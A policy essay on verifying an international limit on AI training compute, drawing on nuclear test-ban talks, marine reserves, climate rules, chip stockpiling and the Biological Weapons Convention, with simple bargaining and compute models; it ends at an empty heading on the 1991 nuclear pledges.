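Mark Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, doubts that better technology will be enough. In *Proving the Negative* (2026), he considers an agreement between the United States and China under which each must declare training runs above a threshold and let the other monitor them. This is milder than a cap, since developers could still train large models if they gave notice.

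He argues that solving one verification problem in AI can worsen another. A government that fears espionage restricts the data it provides, which leaves its rival unsure whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival's capital use that uncertainty to demand a higher standard. Meeting that standard requires more intrusive monitoring, which increases the fear of espionage.

AI speeds up the cycle because it makes data more revealing. Seemingly harmless records of chip use could expose a laboratory's schedule or a country's capacity to mobilize computing power in a crisis when combined with satellite images and data on power consumption and hiring. The inspected government also has to consider what its rival could learn by analysing stored records with more capable systems in later years. It may therefore refuse to hand over data that would be safe to share if its rival had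 only today's methods.

Daley's main remedy, which he calls filterability, is to design equipment and procedures that separate the evidence of compliance from everything else and let the inspected party check what inspectors collected and kept. He also wants joint panels to test possible methods of evasion in advance, so that opponents cannot invent a new technical objection whenever a deal is close. He expects these steps to slow the loop but not end it, and admits that nobody has shown that filterability works against a hostile state.

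The argument is plausible, but Daley does not measure any of its links. If new sensors add much assurance and leak little information, the loop stops after a round or two, as it did with the INF missile sensor. The loop grows only if each response creates more fear or doubt than the one before it. An announcement could strengthen the loop, because it gives opponents a public promise to attack, or weaken it, because it gives leaders a reason to settle before another round of demands begins.

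### A small model of weak deals, strong deals and deadlock

A simple model with invented numbers makes the effect of publicity easier to see. One government monitors and the other is inspected, although in a real agreement each would do both. Let p be the probability that monitoring detects a significant violation in time to respond.

The monitoring government gains V from the deal. Undetected cheating would do it harm H, so its expected loss is (1 − p)H. If its leaders have announced the deal, walking away costs them A. They accept if

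V − (1 − p)H ≥ −A, which means p ≥ 1 − (V + A)/H.

Suppose V is 2 and H is 10. Before any announcement, A is 0, and the leaders need a detection probability of at least 0.8. If an announcement raised A to 2, they would accept 0.6, and if it raised A to 8, they would sign with no monitoring.

Publicity also attracts critics. Suppose they impose a political cost of C(1 − p), which is higher when the checks are weaker. The minimum becomes

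p ≥ 1 − (V + A)/(H + C).

When A is 2, the minimum is again 0.8 if C is 10, and higher if C is larger. Announcing a limit raises A, and promising a *verifiable* one probably raises C as well.

The inspected government gains W from the deal and loses Kp through intrusion. Its leaders lose B if they walk away, so they accept the deal if W − Kp ≥ −B. The highest p they will allow is therefore (W + B)/K. If W is 3 and K is 5, that is 0.6 when B is 0 and 0.8 when B is 1.

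| Who would pay for failure or weak checks | A | C | B | Minimum p | Maximum p | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No deal |
| Monitoring leaders, for failure | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Weak deal |
| Inspected leaders, for failure | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Strong deal |
| Both, for failure | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.8 | Depends on bargaining |
| Monitoring leaders, for failure and weak checks | 2 | 10 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.6 | No deal |
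| Both for failure, monitoring leaders also for weak checks | 2 | 10 | 1 | 0.8 | 0.8 | Strong deal |
| The same, with harsher critics | 2 | 30 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | No deal |

Publicity produces a weak deal when it mainly hurts the side that wanted strong checks, and a strong deal when it pressures the side that resisted them or when critics keep the minimum high and the inspected side gives way. A separate promise to keep foreign inspectors out can also block a deal, because it makes intrusion more damaging domestically. If that promise raises K from 5 to 8, the maximum falls to 0.5 even with B at 1.

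The model treats cheating as certain unless monitoring catches it. In practice, a good chance of detection may deter a government from cheating, so 0.6 could be safer than it looks. The model also assumes that a response to detected cheating removes all the harm. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* cites a 1961 warning by the American strategist Fred Iklé that democracies might find it politically difficult to respond to a detected evasion. The nuclear-policy scholars George Perkovich and James Acton consider enforcement a bigger problem than verification, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2010).

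Their concern greatly changes the result. Suppose a response to detected cheating repairs only half the harm. With V at 2, H at 10 and no announcement, even perfect detection leaves the monitoring government with 2 − 5, or −3, so it should refuse the deal at any level of monitoring. An announcement that raised A to 3 would make its leaders accept a deal that still harmed the country.

The model also assumes that a leader loses the same amount by walking away, whatever reason the leader gives, and that the scope of the limit stays fixed. Neither assumption held in the nuclear test-ban talks of 1958 to 1963.

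### The test-ban talks and the unverified moratorium

The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union spent these years trying to agree on a ban on all nuclear tests. *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT* (Richards and Zavales, 1996) describes the early dispute as one about the order of the steps. The Soviet Union wanted to stop testing before setting up controls, while the United States wanted the controls first because it thought secret tests would be easier in a closed society. In 1957 the Soviets moved towards the American position and agreed to a control system before a treaty.

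A Conference of Experts met in Geneva in July and August 1958 to work out what such a system could detect. Explosions in the atmosphere and oceans were fairly easy to detect. Underground explosions were harder because the experts had to distinguish them from earthquakes by their seismic waves, and they had data from only one underground nuclear test. The Soviet delegation proposed 100 to 110 control posts. American physicists calculated that identifying 90% of events equivalent to one kiloton or more would take about 650 stations. The experts settled on a British compromise of 160 to 170 land posts, designed to identify 90% of events of five kilotons or more. Inspectors would have to visit the sites of any events the posts could not identify, but the experts did not agree on who could order a visit.

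The announcement came one day after the conference ended. President Eisenhower proposed starting treaty talks on 31 October and offered to suspend American tests for a year once they began. He could extend the suspension if the parties installed a control system and made progress on other arms-control measures. In *Statement by the President Following the Geneva Meeting of Experts*, he added that stopping tests was not in itself disarmament. All three powers tested heavily in the weeks before the talks. The Soviet Union also carried out some tests after the talks opened, and Eisenhower complained about them in *Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons* (1958).

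New findings soon weakened the technical agreement. In January 1959 the Americans reported that, based on new underground tests called Hardtack II, the agreed network would reach 90% identification only at about 20 kilotons, instead of five. The physicist Albert Latter then calculated that exploding a bomb in a large enough cavity might weaken its seismic signal by a factor of up to 300. The U.S. State Department's *Report of Joint U.S.–U.K. Technical Group* concluded that this possibility required the parties to re-examine the whole control system.

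American officials also considered how a collapse would look. The U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation Among Principals of Geneva Test Group* records the view that a break over controls would be far better for public relations than a break over linking the ban to wider disarmament. In the model's terms, A was smaller if the leader could blame verification. This weakens the argument that an announcement pushes leaders to accept poor checks, because the other side's refusal of inspection may be the least embarrassing reason to walk away.

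The suspension nevertheless continued without its conditions being met. No control system was in place when the American commitment expired at the end of 1959. Eisenhower declared the country free to resume testing but promised notice first, in *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*. It did not resume until September 1961. For nearly three years, Washington observed a limit on underground tests that it would not write into a treaty without better verification. Leaders may have feared the blame for resuming first. They also had a strategic reason to hold back, since a government panel led by the physicist Hans Bethe had advised in 1958 that continued testing would erode the American lead.

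The public seems to have paid little attention. Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* described public debate in the first year of the suspension as almost nil until Governor Nelson Rockefeller called for new tests. That fits Edelman's idea that a public act can quiet people's concern, but one magazine's impression is weak evidence for it.

The moratorium ended at the end of August 1961, when the Soviet Union began its most extensive test series so far. The Soviet government blamed French tests and the crisis over Berlin, but it had clearly been preparing for some time. American officials had not even let their weapons laboratories buy cable, in case that suggested a plan to resume testing. Bethe later led another panel, which concluded that the Soviets had done much of the preliminary research during the moratorium. Seismic stations would not have detected this research, and the moratorium,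 which covered only explosions, did not prohibit it.

### Three inspections or seven

By 1961 the Americans wanted twenty inspections a year on Soviet territory and the Soviets offered three. In December 1962, Kennedy wrote to Khrushchev to try to clear up a misunderstanding about the American position (Kennedy, 1963, *Letter to Chairman Khrushchev on Nuclear Testing*). Khrushchev believed that an American negotiator had offered to accept between two and four inspections, while the negotiator said he had mentioned only eight to ten. Khrushchev replied that inspection was unnecessary and that he would allow two or three solely to reach agreement. Washington later lowered its demand to seven, as Daley notes, but the two sides never agreed on a number.

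The value of an inspection depended on how many suspicious events inspectors had to choose from. By 1962, American data suggested 10 to 15 unidentified events a year in the Soviet Union above the magnitude then associated with about 20 kilotons. Suppose there were twelve, that inspectors picked sites at random, and that visiting a test site always exposed the test. If one of the twelve was a secret test, three inspections would find it 25% of the time and seven would find it 58% of the time. If three of the twelve were tests, the chance of catching at least one would be 62% with three inspections and 95% with seven. Three inspections could therefore have seriously threatened a government that needed a series of tests.

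In 1959 Carl Romney, a U.S. Air Force seismologist, told Congress that each year 100 to 500 earthquakes in the Soviet Union and China would be indistinguishable from five-kiloton explosions. With 100 such earthquakes, seven inspections would find a single secret test only 7% of the time. By the early 1970s, seismologists had learned that the true number of indistinguishable earthquakes was close to zero.

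Better data also helps explain why the American demand fell from twenty on-site inspections a year to seven. Another likely reason is the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which made an agreement more valuable to both governments. These changes make it impossible to credit the lower demand to the publicity around the talks.

Critics in Washington opposed the Soviet proposals. Edward Teller, a physicist who had promoted nuclear weapons development, told Republican congressmen that accepting them would amount to an unpoliced moratorium. Opponents also pointed to Latter's cavities, which could in principle hide a test, but an American project to build one for a very small explosion had spent more than $3.2 million by 1965 without starting construction. Kennedy needed two-thirds of the Senate, and a comprehensive ban probably lacked the votes even if Moscow had accepted more inspections.

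### A treaty without underground tests

The governments ended the deadlock by limiting the ban to tests in the atmosphere, space and the oceans. Khrushchev accepted these terms in July 1963 and dropped his demand for a moratorium on underground tests. He had rejected a similar offer from Eisenhower in 1959. Jacobson and Stein (1966), in *Diplomats, Scientists, and Politicians*, call the treaty the first major formal arms-control agreement between the two sides of the Cold War. The treaty had no provisions for verification or international control, because each government expected to detect violations with its own instruments.

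In the model, the partial test ban amounts to splitting one limit into parts. Atmospheric tests could already be detected well enough without on-site inspections. For underground tests, the least checking Washington would accept stayed above the most Moscow would allow, so negotiators removed them from the agreement. Years of public commitment to a test ban may have helped produce a treaty of some kind, but they did not make either government give way on inspections.

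The weapons laboratories moved their work underground. The American military chiefs made an extensive underground programme a condition of their support for ratification. Over the next three decades, nuclear states carried out more than 1,500 underground tests, about one a week. The United States and the Soviet Union first agreed to cap the size of their underground tests in the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974.

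Governments could narrow a compute limit in the same way. After announcing a limit on training, they might find that they could agree only on counting large data centres, which satellites can see, and not on checking what the chips inside them calculate. They could then present a real agreement to the public while the activity that had worried people continued inside those data centres.

Governments may also exclude an activity from an agreement just before they learn to monitor it. Richards and Zavales find that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the capability Washington wanted in 1963, without the network the experts had recommended in Geneva. If the three powers had built that network, it would have performed about ten times better than the American government had asked for.

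## What parties do before monitoring begins

Once a limit is announced, governments and AI developers know what they will soon lose. Until monitoring starts, they can train models that the limit would forbid, stockpile chips, move equipment where nobody will look for it, or raise the baseline from which officials will calculate the limit. Governments have done this kind of thing before, as when all three nuclear powers hurried through tests in the weeks before the 1958 moratorium. The best measurements of such behaviour, though, come from fishing, fossil fuels and the chip trade.

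### Fishing before a marine reserve

On 1 January 2015 the Pacific island state of Kiribati closed the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a stretch of ocean about the size of California, to all commercial fishing. McDermott, Meng and colleagues (2019), in *The blue paradox*, used satellite-based estimates of fishing to find out what boats had done before the closure. They found no public mention of a full closure earlier than 1 September 2013, so captains had sixteen months in which they could expect the ban but could still fish.

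More fish or higher prices could also have attracted boats, so the researchers compared the future reserve with the waters around Kiribati's other two island chains, which lie 500 to 1,000 kilometres away and contain mostly the same kinds of tuna. Until August 2013, fishing in the two areas followed nearly the same trend. Fishing then rose in the future reserve and stayed level in the comparison waters. McDermott and colleagues estimated the increase at 130%. The extra fishing equalled the amount that the ban prevented in its first year and a half.

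This careful study covers only one reserve. The researchers could not observe what captains believed, but it is hard to think of another reason for boats to crowd into one area and not the other. The figure may be too low, because Kiribati had given the area weaker protection in 2008, which could have set off an earlier rush before the data begin.

The captains had good reason to believe the announcement, and fishing fell to nearly zero once the ban began. But developers who expected a compute limit to fail would have no reason to hurry. The captains also worked for competing businesses, whereas a government can tell its companies to hold back or speed up. AI is also the harder case because fish stocks can recover during a ban, while the owner of a model trained before the limit can go on using it afterwards.

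### Fossil fuels before climate rules

The economist Hans-Werner Sinn described a similar effect in energy markets and called it the "green paradox". If owners of coal or oil expect a law to reduce their future sales, they have a reason to sell more now. The extra supply lowers the price, so customers burn more.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, looked for this effect using the Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped American greenhouse gas emissions but never became law. In 2009 and 2010, people could bet on the bill's passage in a prediction market, whose price gave a daily estimate of its chances. When the chances rose, the price of oil for later delivery fell.

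Cheap oil might have made the bill more popular, rather than the bill lowering oil prices. But the link between oil prices and the bill's odds of passing was stronger on days when those odds moved sharply, mostly after committee meetings that Congress had scheduled well in advance. Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2%. This effect is much smaller than the rush to fish, and they inferred it from oil prices rather than measured consumption.

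In an earlier study, *Green Expectations*, Lemoine (2013) found that the price of coal rose by $1.30 a ton when the Senate's climate effort unexpectedly collapsed in 2010. This also fits the theory, since owners no longer had a reason to sell early. However, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened in the same week, which makes the effect of the political news hard to isolate. Lemoine also concluded that the bill would still have reduced total emissions if it had passed, so an early rush can make a limit less useful without making it worse than having no limit.

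Lower prices do not always lead to more pollution. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) studied the American Acid Rain Program, which became law in November 1990 and capped sulphur dioxide from older power plants from January 1995. They compared these plants with others that earlier federal rules already restricted. Coal prices fell during the four-year gap, as the theory predicts, but they found no statistically significant increase in coal use across all the plants, and no sign of a switch to dirtier coal. Most plants bought coal under contracts averaging about ten years, so they could not easily take advantage of the lower price. Plants with more flexible supplies did burn more.

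The same would probably be true of AI developers. A company with spare chips, electricity and staff could begin extra training runs within weeks of an announcement, but one still waiting for a power connection could not.

An announcement can also lead people to hold back before the rules take effect. A modelling study led by Nico Bauer found that investors start leaving coal power ten years before a government introduces a carbon price, because a new plant would not run long enough to repay its cost. This cut emissions by 5 to 20% and outweighed the green paradox, in which owners of fossil fuels sell more before the policy begins, according to *Paris Agreement Triggers Divestment from Coal*, published by the UN's climate secretariat (UNFCCC). But IISD, a sustainable development institute, points out that the study assumed governments can commit themselves years ahead and that investors believe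 them. A training limit would probably discourage investment less than a carbon price does, because a data centre barred from training the largest models can still earn money by serving customers.

### Chips bought ahead of export controls

Chip purchases are a closer parallel, because the buyers are AI companies and the chips would count toward a compute limit. The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since 2022. Nvidia, the leading chip designer, responded by making weaker chips that it could still sell there, most recently the H20.

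In 2024 ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent began to prepare for a ban on the H20 as well. They asked Nvidia for about a million of the chips, roughly a year's supply worth more than $12 billion, ideally by the end of May 2025, according to KrASIA's *ByteDance, Alibaba, and Tencent stockpile billions worth of Nvidia chips*. Nvidia had shipped several billion dollars' worth when Washington cut off the trade in April. Liu's *Nvidia Faces Dilemma After Chinese Firms Rush to Order $16 Billion* puts Chinese orders in the first three months of 2025 at $16 billion or more. Both reports rely on unnamed sources and may count different orders.

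Companies had another motive besides fear of a ban. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had just released cheap and popular models, and Fortune (2025) reported that demand for them was driving H20 orders. Researchers have no equivalent here of the comparison waters around Kiribati, so nobody can say how many chips the companies would have bought without the threat of a ban. But some of the buying was clearly precautionary. One Chinese executive told reporters that every major Chinese technology company had been stockpiling H20s.

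In 2024, Chinese firms also stockpiled Samsung's high-bandwidth memory, a component of AI chips, because they expected new American restrictions. China accounted for about 30% of Samsung's revenue from this memory in the first half of that year, according to a source quoted by The Jakarta Post (2024).

The purchases of chipmaking machines are an even closer parallel, because the firms were reacting to an expected agreement between governments. Pan, in *Tech war*, describes Chinese chipmakers scrambling for equipment while suppliers still did not know what joint export rules the United States, Japan and the Netherlands would agree on. In June and July 2023, China imported $5 billion of this equipment, 70% more than a year earlier, according to Tom's Hardware's *China Imports $5 Billion Worth of Chipmaking Tools*. The increase over the whole of 2023 was much smaller, at 14%, according to Tsui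 (2024) in *China races to buy chip-making equipment as US cracks down on exports*.

Imports rose by 44% in the first seven months of 2024, according to Mobile World Live. If firms had merely moved their purchases forward, imports should have dropped by then. They may have risen because chipmakers feared further controls, or because China's chip industry was growing.

Washington imposed export controls on Chinese firms, so Beijing had no reason to discourage stockpiling. Two governments that had agreed to restraint, by contrast, could ask their companies not to stockpile. But each would still benefit if its own companies bought early, and without monitoring neither could be sure that the other had asked.

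### What a year without monitoring allows

Suppose two governments announce that they will forbid training runs of 10^26 operations or more, and that both the ban and the inspections will begin in twelve months. One developer has 100,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 operations a second, and uses them at 40% of that speed. Together they perform

100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^19 operations a second.

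A run of 10^26 operations would take 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. The developer could complete twelve such runs before the ban, or a single run nearly thirteen times as large. If it doubled its chips after six months, it would have time for almost nineteen runs of 10^26 operations.

A cluster of this size is no longer unusual. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said in 2024 that it was running 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at one site, and an H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second. KrASIA puts the H20's computing power for training at about a tenth of the H100's, so the million H20s that the three Chinese companies wanted would have matched the whole cluster in the example. Developers seldom publish the size of their newest training runs, so it is harder to tell how 10^26 operations compares with them. The research group Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, which OpenAI released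 in 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of 10^26.

Twelve runs is a maximum, because developers also need their chips for experiments and customers. If large runs normally take up a third of the cluster's time, the developer can do four a year. If it reacted as strongly as the fishing fleets did, it would do about nine instead. The five extra runs would make up for those it lost in the first fifteen months of the ban.

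This comparison leaves out improvements in algorithms, which would probably make a run next year produce a better model than a run of the same size today. Models trained in a hurry are therefore a poor substitute for those the ban prevents later. However, the developer could keep improving its finished models with runs too small to reach the threshold.

A cap on chips would encourage countries to buy more before inspectors count them, especially if governments expressed the cap as a cut from current holdings. Suppose a country has a million chips when the agreement is announced and 1.5 million at the first count. A 20% cut would leave it with 1.2 million, more than it started with. A rival that also started with a million but bought none in the meantime would go down to 800,000. Both parties can work out in advance that acting honestly would put them at a disadvantage.

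Developers can also move their chips. KrASIA reports that Chinese companies looked into buying Nvidia chips outside China and setting up subsidiaries abroad. Alibaba already has data centres in 13 countries besides mainland China and Hong Kong. Counting chips by territory would miss those held abroad, and counting them by owner would require tracing who controls each subsidiary. A developer with 100,000 chips could instead divide them among twenty sites of 5,000 at home, small enough for some monitors to overlook. Spreading a single training run over distant sites would slow it down, but the developer could run smaller jobs at each site, or bring the chips back together if the agreement failed.

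### The unequal-restraint objection

In the examples so far, both sides have the same opportunity to exploit the gap, but Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, expect China to exploit it more than the United States. They argue that the rule of law would make American companies more or less obey an agreement, while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure Chinese companies did not. They compare this with Germany's violations of the Versailles Treaty and the Soviet Union's record on nuclear arms control. They also think that China, which is behind in the most capable models and the hardware to run them, would gain from any slowdown it did not observe. They would rather the United States kept denying China access to chips.

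The objection is strongest against a limit that takes effect immediately and has no monitoring. An American company that broke it would have to worry about its employees, its shareholders and the press, while a Chinese company would have less to fear from all three.

This argument has less force when the limit starts later. Until then, neither side breaks a promise by training large models, and the side with more computing power can train more of them. If Dodge and Hochberg are right about the hardware, that side is the United States. Their argument about the rule of law also depends on a law being in force, and American developers might be legally free to keep training large models for much of the interim.

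Supporters of an early limit can also reply that governments already learn a good deal about each other without inspectors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Inspections Without Inspectors* proposes verifying nuclear arms control mainly by satellite, now that Russia opposes intrusive inspections, and cites SALT II as a precedent. The proposal aims to detect a significant build-up quickly. For AI, though, satellites would show data centres but not what their chips were doing.

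Some of Dodge and Hochberg's evidence supports this reply. To show how badly export controls work, they cite a Reuters review of more than fifty public tender documents, which found at least eleven Chinese organisations seeking restricted American chips through cloud services. They also mention a criminal case in Singapore against three men accused of misleading the server makers Dell and Supermicro about where servers containing restricted Nvidia chips were going. (By their own account, the AI model Claude largely wrote the part of the article containing these examples, and they edited it.) In both examples, outsiders found out that the controls were leaking without carrying out an inspection. The reports of H20 stockpiling didn't depend on inspections either, since they came from suppliers and other people in the trade.

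Such information is patchy, and most of it concerns purchases rather than training. It is also easier to obtain from an open society. Suppose a forbidden programme had a 20% chance of exposure each month in the United States and a 5% chance in China. Over a year, the chance of exposure would be 93% for the American programme and 46% for the Chinese one. These figures are invented, but they suggest a fair reading of the dispute, which is that a Chinese government planning to cheat would take a real risk, though a much smaller one than an American government would.

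The two governments could narrow the difference by learning more from their own companies. They have agreed to set up a channel for reporting dangerous AI incidents to each other. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says that each government would first need domestic rules requiring major AI companies to report serious incidents. Officials who can require such reports could later require reports of large training runs, though Washington would still have to trust Beijing to pass them on.

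### Remedies and what they cost

An agreement can remove some of the reward for hurrying by basing its limit on an earlier date. The Acid Rain Program, enacted in 1990, based older plants' emission allowances on the fuel they had burned between 1985 and 1987, so a plant that burned more coal in 1991 gained no extra allowances. If the agreement in the chip example had used holdings from before the announcement, the country that bought half a million extra chips would have had to reduce its holdings to 800,000, like its rival.

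A backdated baseline needs reliable records from a time when nobody was keeping them for this purpose. Power plants had fuel records. Nvidia and its distributors have sales records, but these will not list smuggled chips under the right country, and Chinese manufacturers might not show theirs to foreigners. Negotiators could also spend months arguing about the date, because an early one favours whichever country was ahead at the time and penalizes companies that have since expanded for ordinary commercial reasons. A backdated baseline works only for things that people can still count and give up, so it does nothing about a training run that has already finished.

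Immediate declarations would help with the records. Each government could publish, or hand over privately, a list of its large data centres and the chips in them on the day of the announcement. Under a proposal in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, a jointly run secretariat would compare reports of chip use with chip inventories. The comparison would be more useful if the inventories dated from before the parties had time to hide anything.

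A government could lie in its declaration, but doing so would create a risk for it. If inspectors later found 130,000 chips of an older model at a site that had declared 100,000, the government would have to explain where the others came from. Without the declaration, it could say that they had been there all along. An honest declaration has greater drawbacks, because the government would reveal its computing capacity before receiving any assurance in return, and China would have to admit to holding chips that American export controls were meant to keep out.

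McDermott and colleagues recommend shortening the period in which officials design a marine reserve, and the same advice could apply to compute. In the example, a thirty-day gap leaves time for one run instead of twelve. But even thirty days can be enough for a rush. In October 2023 the United States gave thirty days' notice of wider chip controls, and Nvidia tried to deliver orders meant for 2024 before they took effect (Fortune, 2023). Within about a week, the US government told Nvidia that the rules applied at once.

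Two governments that must pass laws, hire inspectors and install equipment cannot act as quickly as one government changing its own trade rules, especially when some of the equipment does not exist yet. A short deadline would force them either to start on time with whatever monitoring was ready or to miss a date they had announced to the world. Starting with what was ready would reduce the rush but weaken the checks.

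The Acid Rain study suggests another remedy. In states where regulators had to approve each plant's compliance plan in advance, plants reduced the sulphur content of their coal before the cap began. Governments could require AI developers to file similar plans during the interim period, including a schedule of planned large runs. Developers seeking approval would have a reason not to behave badly beforehand. This approach needs a domestic regulator with enough staff to read the plans and the authority to reject them. It also does little to reassure the other country, which cannot see whether the regulator is doing its job.

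Finally, the parties could agree that the limit binds nobody until monitoring works. This answers most of Dodge and Hochberg's objection, because neither side has to hold back on trust. It also makes the rush legal, and anyone who took the announcement to mean that training had slowed would be mistaken. The larger problem is that a party that benefits from the gap has a reason to prolong it. It could raise another objection to the inspectors' equipment or ask for another technical study, and in the example each month of delay would allow another run of 10^26 operations.

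## Agreements whose monitoring stayed weak

Three American presidents announced arms commitments before anyone had agreed how to check the other side, and strong monitoring never followed. Richard Nixon renounced biological weapons in 1969. George H. W. Bush promised in 1991 to scrap or withdraw most of America's short-range nuclear weapons. In 2018 Donald Trump signed a statement in which North Korea promised to work towards denuclearisation.

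These cases fit the idea that early publicity leads governments to accept poor checks, but weak monitoring is common however an agreement begins. Wan, Tefera and colleagues (2026), in *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI*, sorted 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 by how the parties oversee them, and nearly 40% had no oversight. The count came from a two-day research event, so it is probably rough, but it is reason enough to look for other explanations for weak monitoring.

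### The Biological Weapons Convention

On 25 November 1969, Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons whatever other countries did, and would limit its research to defences such as immunisation. According to Bidgood and Revill (2026), in *Arms Control in a Time of Mistrust*, an official review had found the weapons slow, unreliable and of little value to a country with a large nuclear arsenal. Protests over the use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam added pressure. The United States began destroying its stocks in 1971 and invited the Soviet health minister to visit a converted weapons facility. These steps were voluntary, and no other government had a right to ask for more.

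Britain had already proposed a treaty banning only biological weapons, but the Soviet Union wanted a single ban that also covered chemical weapons. According to the U.S. Department of State's history of the resulting treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention, the United States argued that many states kept chemical weapons to deter attack and would not give them up without reliable assurance that others were doing the same. American officials thought biological weapons posed fewer such problems and could be banned first. The Soviet Union agreed to separate the two in March 1971, and that August it and the United States submitted identical drafts. Bidgood and Revill cite a historian's judgement that the two governments rushed and "gutted" the British text, and suggest that both cared more about the nuclear talks then under way.

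The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972. It provides for no inspections, no routine declarations and no organisation to carry them out. A government that suspects a violation can consult the other parties or complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The convention bans germs and toxins in types and quantities that have no peaceful justification, so the same equipment can be legal or illegal depending on its owner's purpose. Checking compliance therefore often involves judging intent, as *Putting Teeth in the Biological Weapons Convention*, in Issues in Science and Technology, points out.

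Few people objected at the time. The UN General Assembly endorsed the text by 110 votes to none. France abstained, partly because it thought the international controls inadequate, and China called the convention a sham, criticising it for leaving out chemical weapons. The chairman of the US Senate's arms control subcommittee said in the Congressional Record that he was satisfied. Historians at the U.S. Department of State write that Nixon's announcement was supposed to prepare the way for ratification. A dispute over tear gas and herbicides delayed the Senate's approval until December 1974, when the vote was unanimous.

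Meanwhile, the Soviet Union was violating the agreement it had signed. Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, dates the Soviet decision to build a large new programme to about the time Nixon ended the American one. Besides five military facilities, nearly 50 institutes and production plants worked on biological weapons under civilian cover, according to Issues in Science and Technology's *Bioweapons from Russia*. Western governments learned the programme's full scale only after senior scientists defected in 1989 and 1992. They had received a strong hint in 1979, when anthrax killed dozens of people in Sverdlovsk. American officials suspected a leak from a weapons plant and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, but no inspector had the right to visit the site.

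American openness did not reassure the Soviet side either. Bidgood and Revill quote Sergei Rogov, the head of a Moscow research institute, as saying that the Soviet military would not have believed the American assurances no matter what the United States did to prove them.

### Four decades of trying to add checks

In 1986 the parties agreed to exchange information each year about their biodefence programmes and highest-security laboratories. In 1991 they set up a group of government experts, known as VEREX, to study whether the ban could be verified. The experts met four times in 1992 and 1993 and examined 21 possible measures. Some could be done from a distance, such as reading scientific publications or studying satellite images. Others, such as interviewing staff, taking samples or installing instruments, required access to a site. The experts assessed what each measure would miss, whether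 it could distinguish forbidden from permitted work, and what commercial secrets it might expose.

They concluded by consensus that some of the measures would help to strengthen the convention and increase confidence in it. That is much weaker than finding that inspectors could reliably detect a violation. In 1994, a conference set up a group to negotiate a legally binding text and told it, in similarly cautious wording, to consider "possible verification measures" (mandate reproduced in Dando and Whitby, 2025).

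American governments of both parties supported these efforts. According to the Arms Control Association, the Reagan administration was in office for the data exchange, the first Bush administration took part in VEREX, and the Clinton administration helped start the negotiations. By 2001 the chairman of the talks had produced a 218-page compromise. On 25 July the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, told the other delegations that the United States could not support it, even with changes.

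Mahley (2001), in *Mahley Statement on Biological Weapons Protocol*, compared monitoring for biological weapons with monitoring for chemical weapons. The main ingredients of chemical weapons come from a limited number of chemical plants, which need recognisable equipment because the materials are toxic and corrosive. Governments could declare all these plants, inspectors could visit them regularly, and an undeclared plant would itself be suspicious. But almost any sizeable biological facility could be turned to weapons work, and the United States alone had thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of relevant sites, which kept changing. The draft protocol required governments to declare only some of them, and inspectors would visit only some of those declared.

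Such visits might find little, as an invented example shows. Suppose a country has 10,000 relevant sites, declares 500 of them at random, and receives visits to 50 of those each year. Any given site has a 0.5% chance of a visit in a year. A weapons laboratory would have an even lower chance, because its government would try not to declare it. Mahley added that a visit to a guilty site would probably reveal nothing useful, while a visit to an innocent one could expose company or defence secrets.

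Supporters of the protocol thought the United States was rejecting modest benefits because it could not have perfect ones. Inspections can make a violator's work slower and more expensive even if they find little. But the United States was not the only obstacle. Mahley complained that some delegations wanted to abolish separate controls on exports of biological technology, or to remove protections for commercial secrets. *Biological Weapons Breakdown*, by Tucker, reports that Jez Littlewood, who wrote an insider account of the talks, thought the protocol was further from completion than people later claimed. In December 2009 the Obama administration also declined to revive the talks, saying that a binding protocol would not achieve meaningful verification (quoted in Tucker, *Seeking Biosecurity Without Verification*). It is hard to blame the outcome entirely on one president's dislike of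 treaties.

In 2022 the parties put verification back on the agenda by creating a working group to strengthen the convention. The group operates by consensus, so one government can block a result. CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two delegations that had raised objections in recent sessions. In August 2026 the United States also raised questions about the words "legally binding" in the passages on verification.

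By the end of that session, delegates had agreed 93.5% of the draft report at least provisionally, according to CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). The group is further from verification than that figure suggests. Governments can withdraw their agreement to individual paragraphs if the whole report fails, and only five working days remained, from 7 to 11 December. Even an agreed report would bring no inspectors, since the delegates were discussing only a further working group on verification. CBW Events (2026) reports that they still disagreed about whether any arrangements that group considered could be legally binding. Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned that without agreement the whole process could implode.

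A compute limit would fall between Mahley's two examples, because very large data centres are as conspicuous as chemical plants but the calculations inside them are as ambiguous as biological work. Unlike the biological ban, though, a training threshold would limit the number of operations regardless of their purpose, so inspectors would not have to judge a developer's intentions.

### The nuclear pledges of 1991

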